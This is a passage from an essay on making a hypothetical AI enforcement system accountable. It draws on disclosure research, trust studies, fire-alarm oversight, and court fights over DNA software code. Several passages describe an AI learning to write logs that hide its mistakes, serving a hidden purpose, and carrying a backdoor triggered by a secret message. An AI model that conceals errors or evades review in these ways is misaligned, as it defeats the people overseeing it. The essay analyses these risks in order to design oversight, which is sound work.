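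For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 people to join an invented social network called NameDrop. The law professor Sovern describes the participants as undergraduates in a communications class. They could skip the privacy policy by choosing a quick-join option, and 74 per cent did. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, but the average participant spent 51 seconds on them. Ninety-eight per cent missed clauses that allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the National Security Agency and required users to hand over their first-born child. The few who rejected the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted.

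Youth does not explain the result. According to Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*, the same researchers repeated the exercise with 500 adults aged 50 and over, and 83 per cent accepted terms that would have required them to give up an organ.

Both experiments measure what people do when they want to get past a document and nothing has gone wrong yet. This is a fair model of a citizen receiving routine reports from the enforcer, but not of the laboratory director, who would be reading about a decision that had already closed the laboratory.

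### Readers with money at stake

Investors are a better test of whether motivated people read disclosures, because they can lose money by missing something. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (2017), Loughran and McDonald used server records from 2003 to 2012 to count requests for annual reports on EDGAR, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) public database. A listed company's report received an average of only 28.4 requests in total on the day it appeared and the day after. The median was nine on the first day, according to a passage quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports* (2018). Loughran and McDonald concluded that investors generally do not research companies in depth.

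But the records leave out a lot of reading. Li and Sun, in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*, note that investors can get the same information from company websites, Yahoo Finance or Bloomberg. One analyst's download may also inform thousands of clients, so Fung and colleagues' favourable verdict on financial reports could still be right with only 28 requests, if those requests came from people who pass the information on.

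Some hedge funds do seem to benefit from reading SEC filings. Crane, Crotty and Umar (2018), in *Do Hedge Funds Profit from Public Information?*, matched the internet addresses of 557 hedge funds to the SEC's records of who had opened filings. In the month after a fund opened at least one filing, it earned about 1.5 per cent a year more than funds that had opened none, after adjustment for standard risks. The same fund also did better after months when it had read filings than after months when it hadn't. This makes it less likely that the difference arises only because better funds read more, although it doesn't prove that the reading caused the profits.

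Crane and colleagues think most of these funds had an advantage beyond being better at extracting information from documents. After funds opened a company's reports, news about bankruptcy, new debt or legal action was more likely to follow, which suggests that the funds had already learned something elsewhere and were using the filings to make sense of it. The director would start with a similar advantage, knowing what was really in the laboratory's freezers. But a hedge fund also has trained staff and practises every week, while the director may never have seen an enforcement log.

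Even professional readers miss published information. *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* (2018), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises a study by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen. Annual reports were more than six times longer in 2014 than in 1995. Cohen and colleagues compared the wording of successive reports and simulated buying shares in companies whose wording hardly changed while betting against companies whose wording changed a lot. This strategy earned an extra 4 to 7 per cent over the following year. More than 86 per cent of the changes were negative in tone, so investors seem to have been slow to notice bad news that companies had published.

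When more people downloaded a company's current report together with the previous year's, its share price reacted more at the time of filing. Comparing two versions gives readers something specific to look for. The enforcer's readers would probably get more from a marked-up list of every change to its code and rules than from a complete new copy, although the list would be only as reliable as the process that produced it.

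### What AI developers publish

The nearest existing equivalents to the enforcer's account of itself are model cards and system cards, in which AI developers describe what a model can do, how they tested it and what risks they found. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation for five leading models of late 2025 and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of these names, information about evaluation under 52, about training under 38 and about licences under eight.

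When headings differ between documents, readers have to learn each layout before they can compare the contents. Rollover stars avoided this problem because every car was rated on the same scale. Someone comparing the safety tests of two AI models may have to search a technical report, a blog post and a code repository for each, and some of what they want may not be there. More than 90 per cent of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, but only about 65 per cent mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

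The count of 947 measures disorder. It doesn't show how much time readers lose or whether they understand what they find. Most of the documents came from Hugging Face, so the total may not represent the largest developers well. Mamirov and colleagues did not study who reads the documents.

One proposal combines a common core of 20 to 30 fields, published in a form that software can read, with a score for how completely each developer fills in a longer framework. The core would make comparison easier, but the score would reward developers for adding material and not for keeping the document short enough to finish reading. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would expect the list of fields to grow.

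*Information Flooding* (Schulz, 2015) defines flooding as deliberately burying bad facts under irrelevant ones, though too much text can also be an accident. Wells Fargo, an American bank, began processing each day's largest payments first so that customers would run out of money sooner and incur more overdraft fees. It disclosed the policy in one item of a long document, and a judge found that it had gone to great lengths to bury the disclosure. An enforcer could produce irrelevant text with almost no effort, and readers who saw only the volume might mistake it for openness.

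### Reading faster and choosing what matters

Software can already relieve much of the burden. Mamirov and colleagues used language models to search for and grade the documentation of 50 AI models, with three language models voting on each item, for less than $3 in total. Fast reading can also be profitable. In Crane and colleagues' data, the 7 per cent of funds that used programs to collect filings in bulk earned 1.8 per cent a year more than the others.

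Mamirov and colleagues, not the grading software, had already decided what was worth finding. They made information about deception count for 4 points out of 100 and information about energy use for 1. An official responsible for the electricity supply might want to reverse those weights, and reading the documents faster would not settle which weights are right.

Any summary requires choosing what to include. Ben-Shahar and Schneider list more than twenty possible side effects of aspirin, from heartburn to a ruptured intestine, and ask which a doctor should mention. The most likely side effects are not the most serious, and the right choice depends partly on the patient.

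An AI system might read the whole log of the laboratory case in minutes and summarize it in a page. But an accurate summary could still omit the fact the director most needed, such as the sensor's history of false alarms. States could agree in advance on facts that every summary must include, but like the legislators who write mortgage forms, they would have to guess which details a future reader would need.

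## Does disclosure build trust if its readers cannot judge it?

Even if the states guessed well and the one-page summary of the laboratory case included every fact the director needed, the director would still have to decide whether to believe it. Several critics argue that information builds well-founded trust only among readers who can test it. They are responding to advocates of openness, who often assume that trust will follow once enough information is public.

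### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, and excerpts appear under the title *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*. British schools, hospitals and universities were by then publishing many league tables, targets and minutes, yet people kept telling pollsters that they trusted institutions less. O'Neill's explanation is that people trust when they can trace a particular claim to a particular source and make some check of whether that source is honest and reliable, and having a lot of information doesn't by itself let them do this. Large amounts of unsorted information can make them less certain, because they cannot tell who compiled or endorsed any of it. If someone else sorts it for them, they need a reason to trust that person.

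O'Neill argues that deception is the main threat to trust, and that openness does not reliably reduce deception and sometimes encourages it. People who know that the public will read every word may distort the truth, as when head teachers write references too bland to be of any use to an employer. Repeating a claim does not make it more credible either. A second newspaper that copied the first adds no evidence, and ten news stories based on the enforcer's log would be no better evidence than the log.

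Ten years later, in *Which comes first*, O'Neill argued that asking how to restore trust starts in the wrong place. Bernie Madoff defrauded people who trusted him of billions of dollars, and *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) remarks that more trust would not have helped them. People need ways to judge whether somebody is honest, competent and reliable in a specific matter, so that they can trust only those who are. Conduct is often better evidence than documents. A shop that takes back unwanted goods without asking questions shows confidence in what it sells, and people who visibly risk their own money or reputation are easier to believe. The enforcer has no money to risk, but the states behind it could promise to compensate any laboratory it wrongly closed.

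It would be hard to find out whether such measures had worked. O'Neill notes that people's behaviour is good evidence of whether they trust something only when they can opt out of it. People who really distrust tap water, for example, buy bottled water. Nobody could opt out of a global enforcer, so living quietly under it would not show that people trusted it. O'Neill thinks what people tell pollsters is unreliable too.

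The historical part of the argument is weak. O'Neill says trust has apparently receded as transparency advanced, but also argues there is no very good evidence that people trust less than they used to. Even a real decline could have had other causes. The claim about checkable sources doesn't depend on this history, and it leads to a practical proposal that institutions should give an account of themselves to people with the time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it.

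The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks O'Neill underestimates the harm. O'Neill worries that experts will invent reasons to give the public and carry on as before. Nguyen adds that they may stop doing anything they cannot justify to outsiders, even when it is right. For example, Charity Navigator, which rates charities, for years relied mainly on a measure that looks sensible at first glance, how much donated money a charity spent on its own running costs. Charities competed to cut those costs until some had too few staff to work properly.

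An enforcer that had to justify every shutdown to the general public might likewise act only on evidence that laypeople can follow, such as a labelled vial, and ignore a pattern of purchases that would alarm any virologist. States might accept that drawback. Nguyen agrees that aggressive scrutiny is sometimes necessary when the stakes and the risk of corruption are high, and expects less distortion when experts explain themselves to other experts.

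### The missing audience

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford list ten limits of what they call the transparency ideal, the belief that people who can see inside a system can therefore understand and govern it. Some concern technology or timing, but several concern the people who are supposed to inspect the system.

The ideal leaves individuals to find and interpret the information, and it assumes that they have somewhere to discuss it with others. It also equates seeing a system with understanding it. Ananny and Crawford draw on research into how children learn, which suggests that people come to understand a complex system by changing its parts and watching what happens. A reader would probably learn more from a test copy of the enforcer than from the complete file, because they could alter one sensor reading and see whether the enforcer still ordered the shutdown. Unfortunately,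 a group building a virus would probably learn more from the test copy too.

Some readers have bad motives. Ananny and Crawford describe how tobacco companies used public scientific information to keep producing alternative explanations of what their products did. A government caught running a weapons programme could similarly search the enforcer's log for any irregularity that might cast doubt on a justified shutdown. If a log does reveal abuse but nobody can punish it, disclosure may only make people more cynical.

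Ananny and Crawford's list of ten limits is conceptual, and the two do not measure how often each limit occurs or how much harm it does. They accept that holding a system accountable may require access to its code, and they turn each limit into a question for whoever designs the oversight. Their main advice is to study how people and machines work together. In the laboratory case, that would mean asking who supplied the sensor, who set its alarm threshold, and who hears the appeal.

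Kemper and Kolkman (2019) go further in *Transparent to whom?*, arguing, roughly, that an algorithm can't be held to account without people who examine it critically, and that publishing its code and documentation doesn't create such people. They say these people are scarce, because few have the expertise and fewer are willing to use it to review someone else's model. Those who try are always behind, since a model makes decisions much faster than anyone can assess it, and its developers may have replaced it by the time the review is finished.

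Their evidence comes from two and a half years of fieldwork on eight models in government and the analytics industry. One was the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people opened the documentation. They also felt that making the model open had made people less inclined to contest its results, as if the label "open-source" were a reason to believe them.

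Another model, Pensim2, did have expert readers. The United States Congressional Budget Office reviewed it and was well qualified because it used the same kind of simulation. Kemper and Kolkman think this also made the office unlikely to ask whether that kind of simulation was a good idea. Even the people who worked on Pensim2 every day did not understand all of it. One developer could follow how the model applied its parameters but had no idea how anyone had arrived at them.

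Part of the conclusion is true by definition. If being accountable means having to answer to someone, there must be someone to answer to. The more interesting claim, that capable critics are too rare and too slow, has less evidence behind it. The account of the 2050 Calculator rests on its developers' impressions, and nobody compared how people treated the model before and after it was opened. In the Pensim2 interview, one insider did not understand the whole model, but an outsider can find a serious error without understanding everything, as physicists did when they pointed to the timing in the neutrino experiment. Speed also matters less than it seems, because a reviewer who finds a fault in a rule has found it in every decision that applied the rule, however quickly the machine made them.

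Kemper and Kolkman also do not say how large the audience has to be. The shortage of experts is much less worrying if a model needs only three competent reviewers than if it needs thousands.

### When trust rises without becoming more accurate

A rise in trust is desirable only if the system deserves it. Suppose 60 per cent of people trust each of two enforcers, one sound and one faulty. If a disclosure raises both figures to 80 per cent, trust has risen but people are no better at telling the two apart. If a different disclosure instead leaves 75 per cent trusting the sound enforcer and 35 per cent trusting the faulty one, average trust has fallen to 55 per cent, but people judge the enforcers much more accurately. To detect this difference, researchers have to know which system is faulty and compare how people respond to each. The main experiments on disclosure and trust measured only whether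 trust went up or down.

Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a Dutch scholar of public administration, has run many of these experiments on governments. His *Transparency of public decision-making* (2010) compared people who saw no minutes of a local council's meetings with people who saw restricted information about the minutes and people who saw them in full. Those who saw more were significantly more negative about the council. The comparison doesn't show whether transparency failed or the minutes showed a council that argued badly and deserved a lower opinion.

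Even knowing that records are available may not reassure people. *Latent transparency and trust in government*, by Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin, reports two survey experiments that made some people aware of their rights under freedom-of-information law. The researchers expected this to increase trust in government agencies, but it tended to make no difference or to reduce trust slightly. An enforcer's designers should therefore not count on the public feeling safer just because anyone can get the logs.

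The amount of explanation matters as well. Kizilcec tested this in *How Much Information?* (2016), using an online course where students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh, lenient or careless graders. The 103 students in the analysis were randomly divided into three groups. The first group saw only their grade. The second also read that the system had corrected for bias and accuracy, and the name of the statistical procedure it used. The third saw all of this plus the individual peer grades and how the system had adjusted them.

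The students then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair it was, how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. Students had also graded their own essays, so Kizilcec could identify students whose grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

| What students saw | Average trust, grade lower than expected | Average trust, other students |
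|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and an explanation of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, the explanation and the individual peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The explanation closed the gap in trust between disappointed students and the rest, but adding the raw grades reopened it. Among students who got roughly what they expected, the amount of information made no reliable difference. Kizilcec suggests that the raw grades either confused the disappointed students or drew their attention back to a result they thought unfair.

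With 103 people spread over six cells, the exact numbers are uncertain. The score also mixes trust with a student's sense of understanding, which an explanation could raise without raising trust. But the result in the middle row is worrying for anyone who wants disclosure to work as a check. The explanation mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few students on an ordinary course could have evaluated, and none of them had the data to test it. It still seems to have restored the trust of the students with the most reason to complain. Kizilcec did not test a false explanation, so we don't know whether the students would have rejected one.

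The laboratory's director is like a disappointed student. These results suggest that the enforcer, or the officials who run it, could best calm the director down with a short, fair-sounding account of the procedure and no data. But the director would need the data to prepare an appeal, even if it made the director angrier.

### The fire-alarm reply

The critics mostly ask what disclosure does for its readers. Defenders can answer that it also affects the discloser, who may behave better because somebody might look. This works even if very few people look, provided they can alert others.

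The classic version of the idea comes from political science. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) tried to explain why the United States Congress seemed to put so little effort into supervising government agencies. They distinguished two methods. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for misconduct itself. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures for citizens and interest groups to complain, and acts when they do. Fire alarms take Congress much less effort, and an agency that expects complaints has a reason to avoid causing them, so Congress may be in control even when it seems inattentive.

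Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe how other scholars extended the idea. Few voters study their representative's voting record, but election challengers search it for something to use, and representatives vote with that in mind. On an American appeals court, a dissenting judge can alert the Supreme Court that the other two judges on the panel have departed from its doctrine. The Toxics Release Inventory seems to have worked partly this way, since a few journalists and officials read the figures and companies reacted.

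This reply answers Kemper and Kolkman's worry about the size of the critical audience, because that audience can be tiny. Its weakness is that a lack of complaints about an agency is ambiguous. The threat of complaints may be keeping the agency honest, or the people it harms may not know what it is doing. The reply works only if at least one reader can find the problem, has a motive to look, can get others to believe the warning, and can reach someone with the power to act.

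#### A capable reader

A wrongful shutdown would leave someone able to judge the disclosure. The director knows what was in the freezers and can compare that with the log, perhaps with help from a virologist and an engineer. Other failures have no such witness. If the enforcer overlooks a real weapons project, only the people building the weapon know. If it performs all its visible duties while serving a hidden purpose, like the fictional Consensus-1, people may not feel any harm until it is too late to object. Finding such failures would take people who can draw conclusions from the code, logs or proofs without a victim to tell them where to start.

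Some would say it is not enough for a handful of specialists to be able to judge a disclosure. Germany's constitutional court took this view of voting machines when it required that ordinary voters be able to check them.

#### A motive to look

The director has a motive to examine the enforcer's decisions, and so do rival governments, which would look closely at how it treats their own laboratories. But people with such motives tend to complain about only one kind of error. Cameron and Gordon describe the economist Canice Prendergast's analysis of agencies that provide services, in which clients complain when an agency wrongly refuses them something but never when it wrongly gives them something, just as students don't protest a grade that is too high. Laboratories would likewise complain about wrongful shutdowns but not wrongful clearances, which would add to the pressure on the enforcer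 to be lenient. States would have to pay someone to search for missed threats, which is police-patrol oversight again.

Members of an enforcement treaty might not pay enough for oversight. Gailmard (2002) modelled an agency that answers to several overseers and found that each may leave the work to the others, so that together they do too little. This becomes more likely as oversight matters more to them and as their methods improve. An enforcement treaty could have well over a hundred members, all of whom would benefit from an audit that any one of them paid for. Better tools for reading logs would not solve this unless the treaty also required members to share the cost of using them.

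#### A way to be believed

The director of a vaccine laboratory and the director of a secret weapons laboratory would both tell the press that the enforcer had made a terrible mistake. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, discusses Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins's model of when a legislature can believe such warnings. A source may be credible because it gives something up to raise the alarm, because it will be punished if caught lying, or because it is known to want what the legislature wants. Bawn points out that the last reason rarely applies to regulation, because the groups that win or lose from a decision usually have more extreme preferences than either the legislature or the agency, and the legislature knows this.

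An appeal body could use the first two reasons. It could require a deposit from anyone who appeals and keep the money if the complaint proves dishonest, although a poor laboratory might then be unable to appeal. Organisations that bring many cases would have reputations to protect, so a scientific academy that had been right nine times out of ten would get a hearing when a first-time complainant might not. Anyone who raises too many alarms over minor matters would lose this advantage. Cameron and Gordon describe this "boy who cried wolf" problem in the courts, where a higher court may start to ignore a judge who dissents too readily.

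A warning helps most if others can verify it themselves. In Cameron and Gordon's model of elections, challengers can inform voters very well only if voters can check the evidence with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent dismisses the evidence as fake and voters often disregard it. The enforcer's critics would do best with something equally easy to check, such as a sensor reading in the published log that differs from a sealed copy held by the laboratory. An argument that the enforcer had misread a genetic sequence would be much harder to use. Few people could follow it, the sequence might be secret for good reason, and the enforcer could produce a fluent rebuttal within seconds. The public would then have to decide which experts to rely on.

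#### Someone with power to act

The agencies McCubbins and Schwartz described answered to a Congress that could rewrite their powers. Unless an appeal body or the member states had similar power over the enforcer, even a correct and believable alarm about it would achieve nothing.

Deterrence also depends on the discloser caring about the consequences. Officials avoid alarms because they want to keep their budgets and careers, and the people who maintain the enforcer, supply its sensors or approve its updates would have the same motive. The AI itself would have to learn a similar concern in training. Its designers could penalise it whenever an appeal succeeds, but that would reward it for any change that makes appeals fail, such as making fewer mistakes or writing logs in which nobody can find them.

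## Who could read the enforcer's code?

If the enforcer did learn to write logs in which nobody could find its mistakes, outsiders might still find those mistakes in its code. American criminal courts have spent years deciding whether defendants may search for mistakes in the code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. The two sides disagree about how long the code would take to read and whether reading it would reveal anything.

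### Ten lines an hour

A laboratory can usually match a clean DNA sample from one person, but it may not be able to interpret a trace from a gun that several people have handled. For such mixtures, the program TrueAllele calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be if the suspect had contributed DNA with how probable it would be if a random person had contributed instead. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, has published the underlying mathematics but keeps the source code as a trade secret.

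In the *Declaration of Mark W. Perlin*, a statement for court, the company's founder calls it "wholly unrealistic" to expect anything meaningful from reading the code, which has about 170,000 lines. He assumes a speed of ten lines an hour. The *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews* (2021), written for the defence in a Pennsylvania gun case, puts an effective speed at about 200 lines an hour, citing a study by Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk. With a working year of 2,000 hours, one person would take eight and a half years to read the code at Perlin's speed and about five months at 200 lines an hour.

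| Lines an hour | Hours needed | Time for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Perlin) | 170,000 ÷ 10 = 17,000 | 8.5 years |
| 50 (a speed in between) | 170,000 ÷ 50 = 3,400 | 1.7 years |
| 200 (Adams and Matthews) | 170,000 ÷ 200 = 850 | 5 months |

Five months is probably too optimistic. Kemerer and Paulk studied programmers on a training course who checked their own short programs, and even at 200 lines an hour or slower they missed almost half of the defects. A stranger reading someone else's mathematics would need longer. But a government could afford even 17,000 hours, and could finish in six months with seventeen readers. A defendant awaiting trial could not pay for that, and neither could the director of the closed biology laboratory.

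The defence also objected to the idea of reading the code from the first line to the last. According to Adams and Matthews, people who inspect large programs use software that searches for common errors, and they run the program one step at a time to see how it reaches a result. They need a copy they can build and run, along with documents explaining what each part should do. Heimdahl and Matthews (2020), in *Declaration of Dr. Mats Heimdahl and Dr. Jeanna Matthews*, wanted to step through TrueAllele on the exact data from the defendant's case. The laboratory director's experts would likewise want to run the enforcer's code on that morning's sensor readings.

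### What the courts allowed

Defence teams in two cases were at first told they could view the code only on a read-only iPad and take notes only with pen and paper, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny*. One defendant was Corey Pickett, whom New Jersey had charged with murder after a shooting in Jersey City. TrueAllele had linked his DNA to a revolver and a ski mask. Cybergenetics wanted a representative to supervise the defence expert and a camera to record the inspection. The expert would also have had to accept automatic liability of $1 million for any breach.

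A New Jersey appeals court rejected these terms in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). It held that defendants who show a particular need may examine the code of novel DNA software, along with its bug reports and records of changes, under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The court reasoned that if understanding the code by eye would take more than eight years, as Perlin estimated, an expert working with a pen under supervision could not review it meaningfully. Three weeks later, in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), a federal judge in Pennsylvania found this reasoning persuasive and ordered the company to produce the code in that case too. The Markup reports that the defence then won an electronic copy it could run.

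If the reviewers found a serious flaw, it had not come up in the next important case by 2026. Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, wrote for a federal appeals court that TrueAllele was reliable enough to present to a jury and that the defendant had no right to its code. The defence had argued that programmers average six errors per thousand lines, which would mean about 1,020 in TrueAllele. The court was not persuaded, and noted that the defence's experts had been allowed to see the code in a different matter. An industry average does not show how many errors remain after testing or how many affect a result.

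The experts' silence is not good evidence that the code is sound either. The protective order that Pickett's lawyers proposed would have barred reviewers from using what they saw for anything except Pickett's defence. Under a similar order, a specialist who found a fault in the enforcer's code during one laboratory's appeal might be unable to warn the next laboratory.

### A reader who found something

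New York City's medical examiner had developed its own program for DNA mixtures, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and prosecutors had relied on it in thousands of cases. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the city to let the defence see the code. Nathaniel Adams, the systems engineer who later worked on the TrueAllele cases, found that FST left a DNA location out of its calculation, without notifying the user, if certain frequencies at that location added up to more than 0.97.

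The medical examiner's office had added this step after it finished testing FST, in response to a defect it had noticed late. It then submitted an article to a scientific journal that mentioned neither the defect nor the change. Adams and Matthews write that the change affected likelihood ratios "under certain circumstances", while other experts told the New Jersey court that the change tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The city later replaced FST with STRmix, a commercial competitor of TrueAllele.

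Adams knew both software and forensic DNA, and could examine the whole program. He also had a published description of FST to compare it with, so he could look for differences without first deciding whether every line was correct. He was working for people who wanted to find a flaw and could take it to a judge. The judge eventually lifted the protective order, and the news organisation ProPublica published the code, so others could check the finding.

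People reading the enforcer's code could make the same kind of comparison if the states published a precise description of what each part of the system should do. Without one, a reader who found a step that discarded evidence could not easily tell whether it was a mistake, a sensible precaution or sabotage.

### Reading or testing

Perlin's more serious argument is that people find errors by running a program on data where they already know the answer. The declaration quotes STRmix's developers, who say that they found every error in their program from its output and that subtle errors would be "nearly impossible" to see in the code. Early in its opinion, the New Jersey court credits the discovery of STRmix's errors to the release of its code, but it later accepts that testing had found them first. STRmix (2021) complained that several briefs in the case had also misdescribed its software.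 FST is therefore better evidence for reading code, because it had passed its validation studies and still contained a step that nobody outside the laboratory knew about.

Testing also has a weakness, because software can work on one input and fail on another that looks almost the same. Heimdahl and Matthews give the example of a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. It might be right when *n* is 92,672 and wrong when *n* is 92,689, because the second total is larger than the biggest number it can store. DNA software is even harder to test, because no one knows the true likelihood ratio for a real crime-scene sample. A tester can check whether the program wrongly includes someone whose DNA was never in a laboratory mixture, but not whether a likelihood ratio of "11.5 trillion" should have been "2 million".

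In Anderson's case, Cybergenetics ran the data through five programs made by other groups, and all gave similar ratios. This is good evidence against an error by TrueAllele's programmers, but weaker evidence against a mistake in an approach that several programs share. Perlin says at least ten other groups use TrueAllele's basic method.

Tests would be good at finding accidental faults in the enforcer that show up often, but they would probably miss a backdoor that opens only for a secret message, because a tester would have to guess the message. Someone reading the code would have a better chance of noticing that the program checks for such a message, although a careful saboteur would disguise the check as something ordinary.

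### Whether code is the right thing to demand

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that seeing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a computer system to account. It is insufficient partly because most people cannot read it. Even experts cannot always predict what a program will do, and computer scientists have proved that no general method can do so for every program. The code also doesn't show what happened in a particular case. For example, the United States awards some visas by lottery. If the government published the lottery program, an official could still run it repeatedly until a friend won, and the published code would look the same.

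They think disclosing the code is unnecessary because cryptography can provide some of the assurance that people want from it. An agency would first publish a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, containing its decision rule. Any later change to the rule would then be detectable. After each decision, the agency would publish a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed rule, applied to that person's data, gives that result. The proof would reveal neither the rule nor the data. A court could open the envelope if it needed to.

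This could help with the closed laboratory, where the evidence includes a genetic sequence too dangerous to publish. The director could confirm that the enforcer had applied the same rule to this laboratory as to every other, without anyone releasing the sequence. It would also have helped with FST. If the city had committed to the version it tested, the later change would have been obvious even to people who had never read the program.

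But a commitment shows only that something changed, and somebody still has to work out whether the new version is worse. A bad rule applied equally to everyone would pass all of these checks. Kroll and colleagues want systems designed so that oversight bodies can examine the rules themselves, which again requires people who can read them. They argue persuasively that publishing code is not enough on its own, but they do not show that the states could do without people who can read it.

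### Open to everyone, read by few

Publishing the code would remove the legal obstacles that TrueAllele's critics faced, but it might not attract many reviewers. OpenSSL is free software that protects much of the world's internet traffic, and anyone can read its code. In 2012 its developers released a version with a small mistake. A visitor could send a server a very short message, describe it as a long one and ask for it back. The server would return the message along with up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in memory, which might include passwords or secret keys. The flaw, known as Heartbleed, stayed in the public code for two years and affected roughly half a million websites.

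A second developer had reviewed the change before it went into OpenSSL and missed the mistake. At the time, the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the richest companies in the world depended on it. Each of them could assume that somebody else was checking. Two groups found the flaw independently in 2014. Neel Mehta of Google was auditing the code, while engineers at the security firm Codenomicon were improving a testing tool, so the episode supports both reading code and testing it. Large technology companies then began to pay for the upkeep of OpenSSL and similar projects.

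An enforcer would attract far more curiosity than an encryption library, and publishing code sometimes brings in skilled volunteers, as it did with Switzerland's internet-voting system. But volunteers choose what interests them, and they might all examine the part that orders shutdowns while nobody looks at the part that updates the sensors. The states could pay several teams to read assigned parts and publish a list of who had read what. AI reviewers might do most of the reading, and could get through 170,000 lines far faster than any person, but people would then need reasons to trust the reviewers.

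### Is this the code that is running?

Even an excellent review of the source code is useless if the enforcer is running different code. Before a computer can run source code, a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine, and somebody can tamper with the result at any point in that process.

An attacker spent about two years winning the trust of the maintainer of xz Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux, and in 2024 put a backdoor into it. The downloaded packages contained a script that activated the backdoor, but it was missing from the public repository, where a reviewer would normally have looked. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the attack after noticing that some logins were taking half a second too long.

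Reviewers can guard against this by building the program themselves from the published code. If the same source always produces exactly the same file, they can compare a short digital fingerprint of their copy with that of the official one. Their compiler could still add hidden code. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor to the login program and, when it compiles a clean compiler, makes that one do the same. Afterwards there is no trace of the change in any source code. Building the program with several unrelated compilers makes such a change much harder to hide.

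The states would also need to know which file the enforcer's machines had loaded. Some chips can compute a fingerprint of the software as it starts and sign it. Outsiders then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which for at least one of the major powers would be a company in a rival country. Inspectors could take chips at random and examine them in their own laboratories, much as arms inspectors x-rayed containers at the other side's missile factories. They would still have to be sure they knew about every machine, because a signed fingerprint from one data centre is no evidence about an undeclared one.

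These fingerprints would have to cover the numerical parameters as well as the programs, because code alone does not determine how a trained model behaves.

### After the next update

A review applies to one version of a program. Upturn, a nonprofit that filed a brief in Pickett's case, pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used against Pickett was newer than every validation study the prosecution had cited. In another case, Adams searched a list of changes to one component of TrueAllele and found the word "bug" 101 times. Most of those entries may describe harmless repairs, but any repair can introduce a new fault.

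In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use that term for cases where even expert users cannot explain why the current version of an AI system gives a different answer from the previous one on the same input. People learn over months when to trust a system and where it tends to go wrong, and after an update their expectations may still be based on the old version. Telling them about every change would overload them, but stopping all updates would leave the system less and less suited to a changing world.

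The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". Ferrario and Hatherley note that many smaller changes fall below that threshold but can still affect how much people should rely on the system. They propose setting thresholds in advance and telling each group of users about the changes that matter to it. Their framework is conceptual and uses a medical AI system as its example. It would be harder to apply to an enforcer, because someone who wanted to weaken the enforcer's rules could divide one large change into twenty small ones, each below the threshold. Reviewers would therefore need to compare each new version with the last one they had fully approved, not just with the previous version.

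It would help to run old cases through both versions and publish those where the decision changed. If the new version would have left the director's laboratory open, the director has grounds for an appeal, and reviewers know which part of the code to read first. This method cannot reveal changes that affect only situations that have never come up.

Reviews also take time, which the enforcer may not have. Once Heartbleed was public, every affected server without the fix was open to attack. If the treaty made the enforcer wait three months for reviewers to approve each update, attackers would have three months to use any flaw that became known. But allowing emergency updates without review would give a dishonest insider a reason to declare emergencies. The states could let an emergency update take effect at once but require the enforcer to return to the last approved version, with its riskiest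 powers suspended, unless reviewers accepted the update within thirty days.

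## Who could read the enforcer's logs?

Someone who has reviewed the enforcer's code knows how it works, but has to read the log to learn what it did to a particular laboratory on a given day. The log must be complete and unaltered, and its readers must find the entries that matter among what could be billions. Engineers have become good at protecting records from tampering, but the system that guards the identity of websites shows that finding the important ones is harder.

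### A log that nobody can quietly change

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to confirm that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a digital document that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these documents, and each browser or operating system keeps a list of the authorities it accepts. Any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless authority can put the users of every site at risk.

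In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), an internet company's account of a later failure, the break-in led engineers to create Certificate Transparency. In this system, public logs record the certificates that authorities issue. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises that at least two logs will record it.

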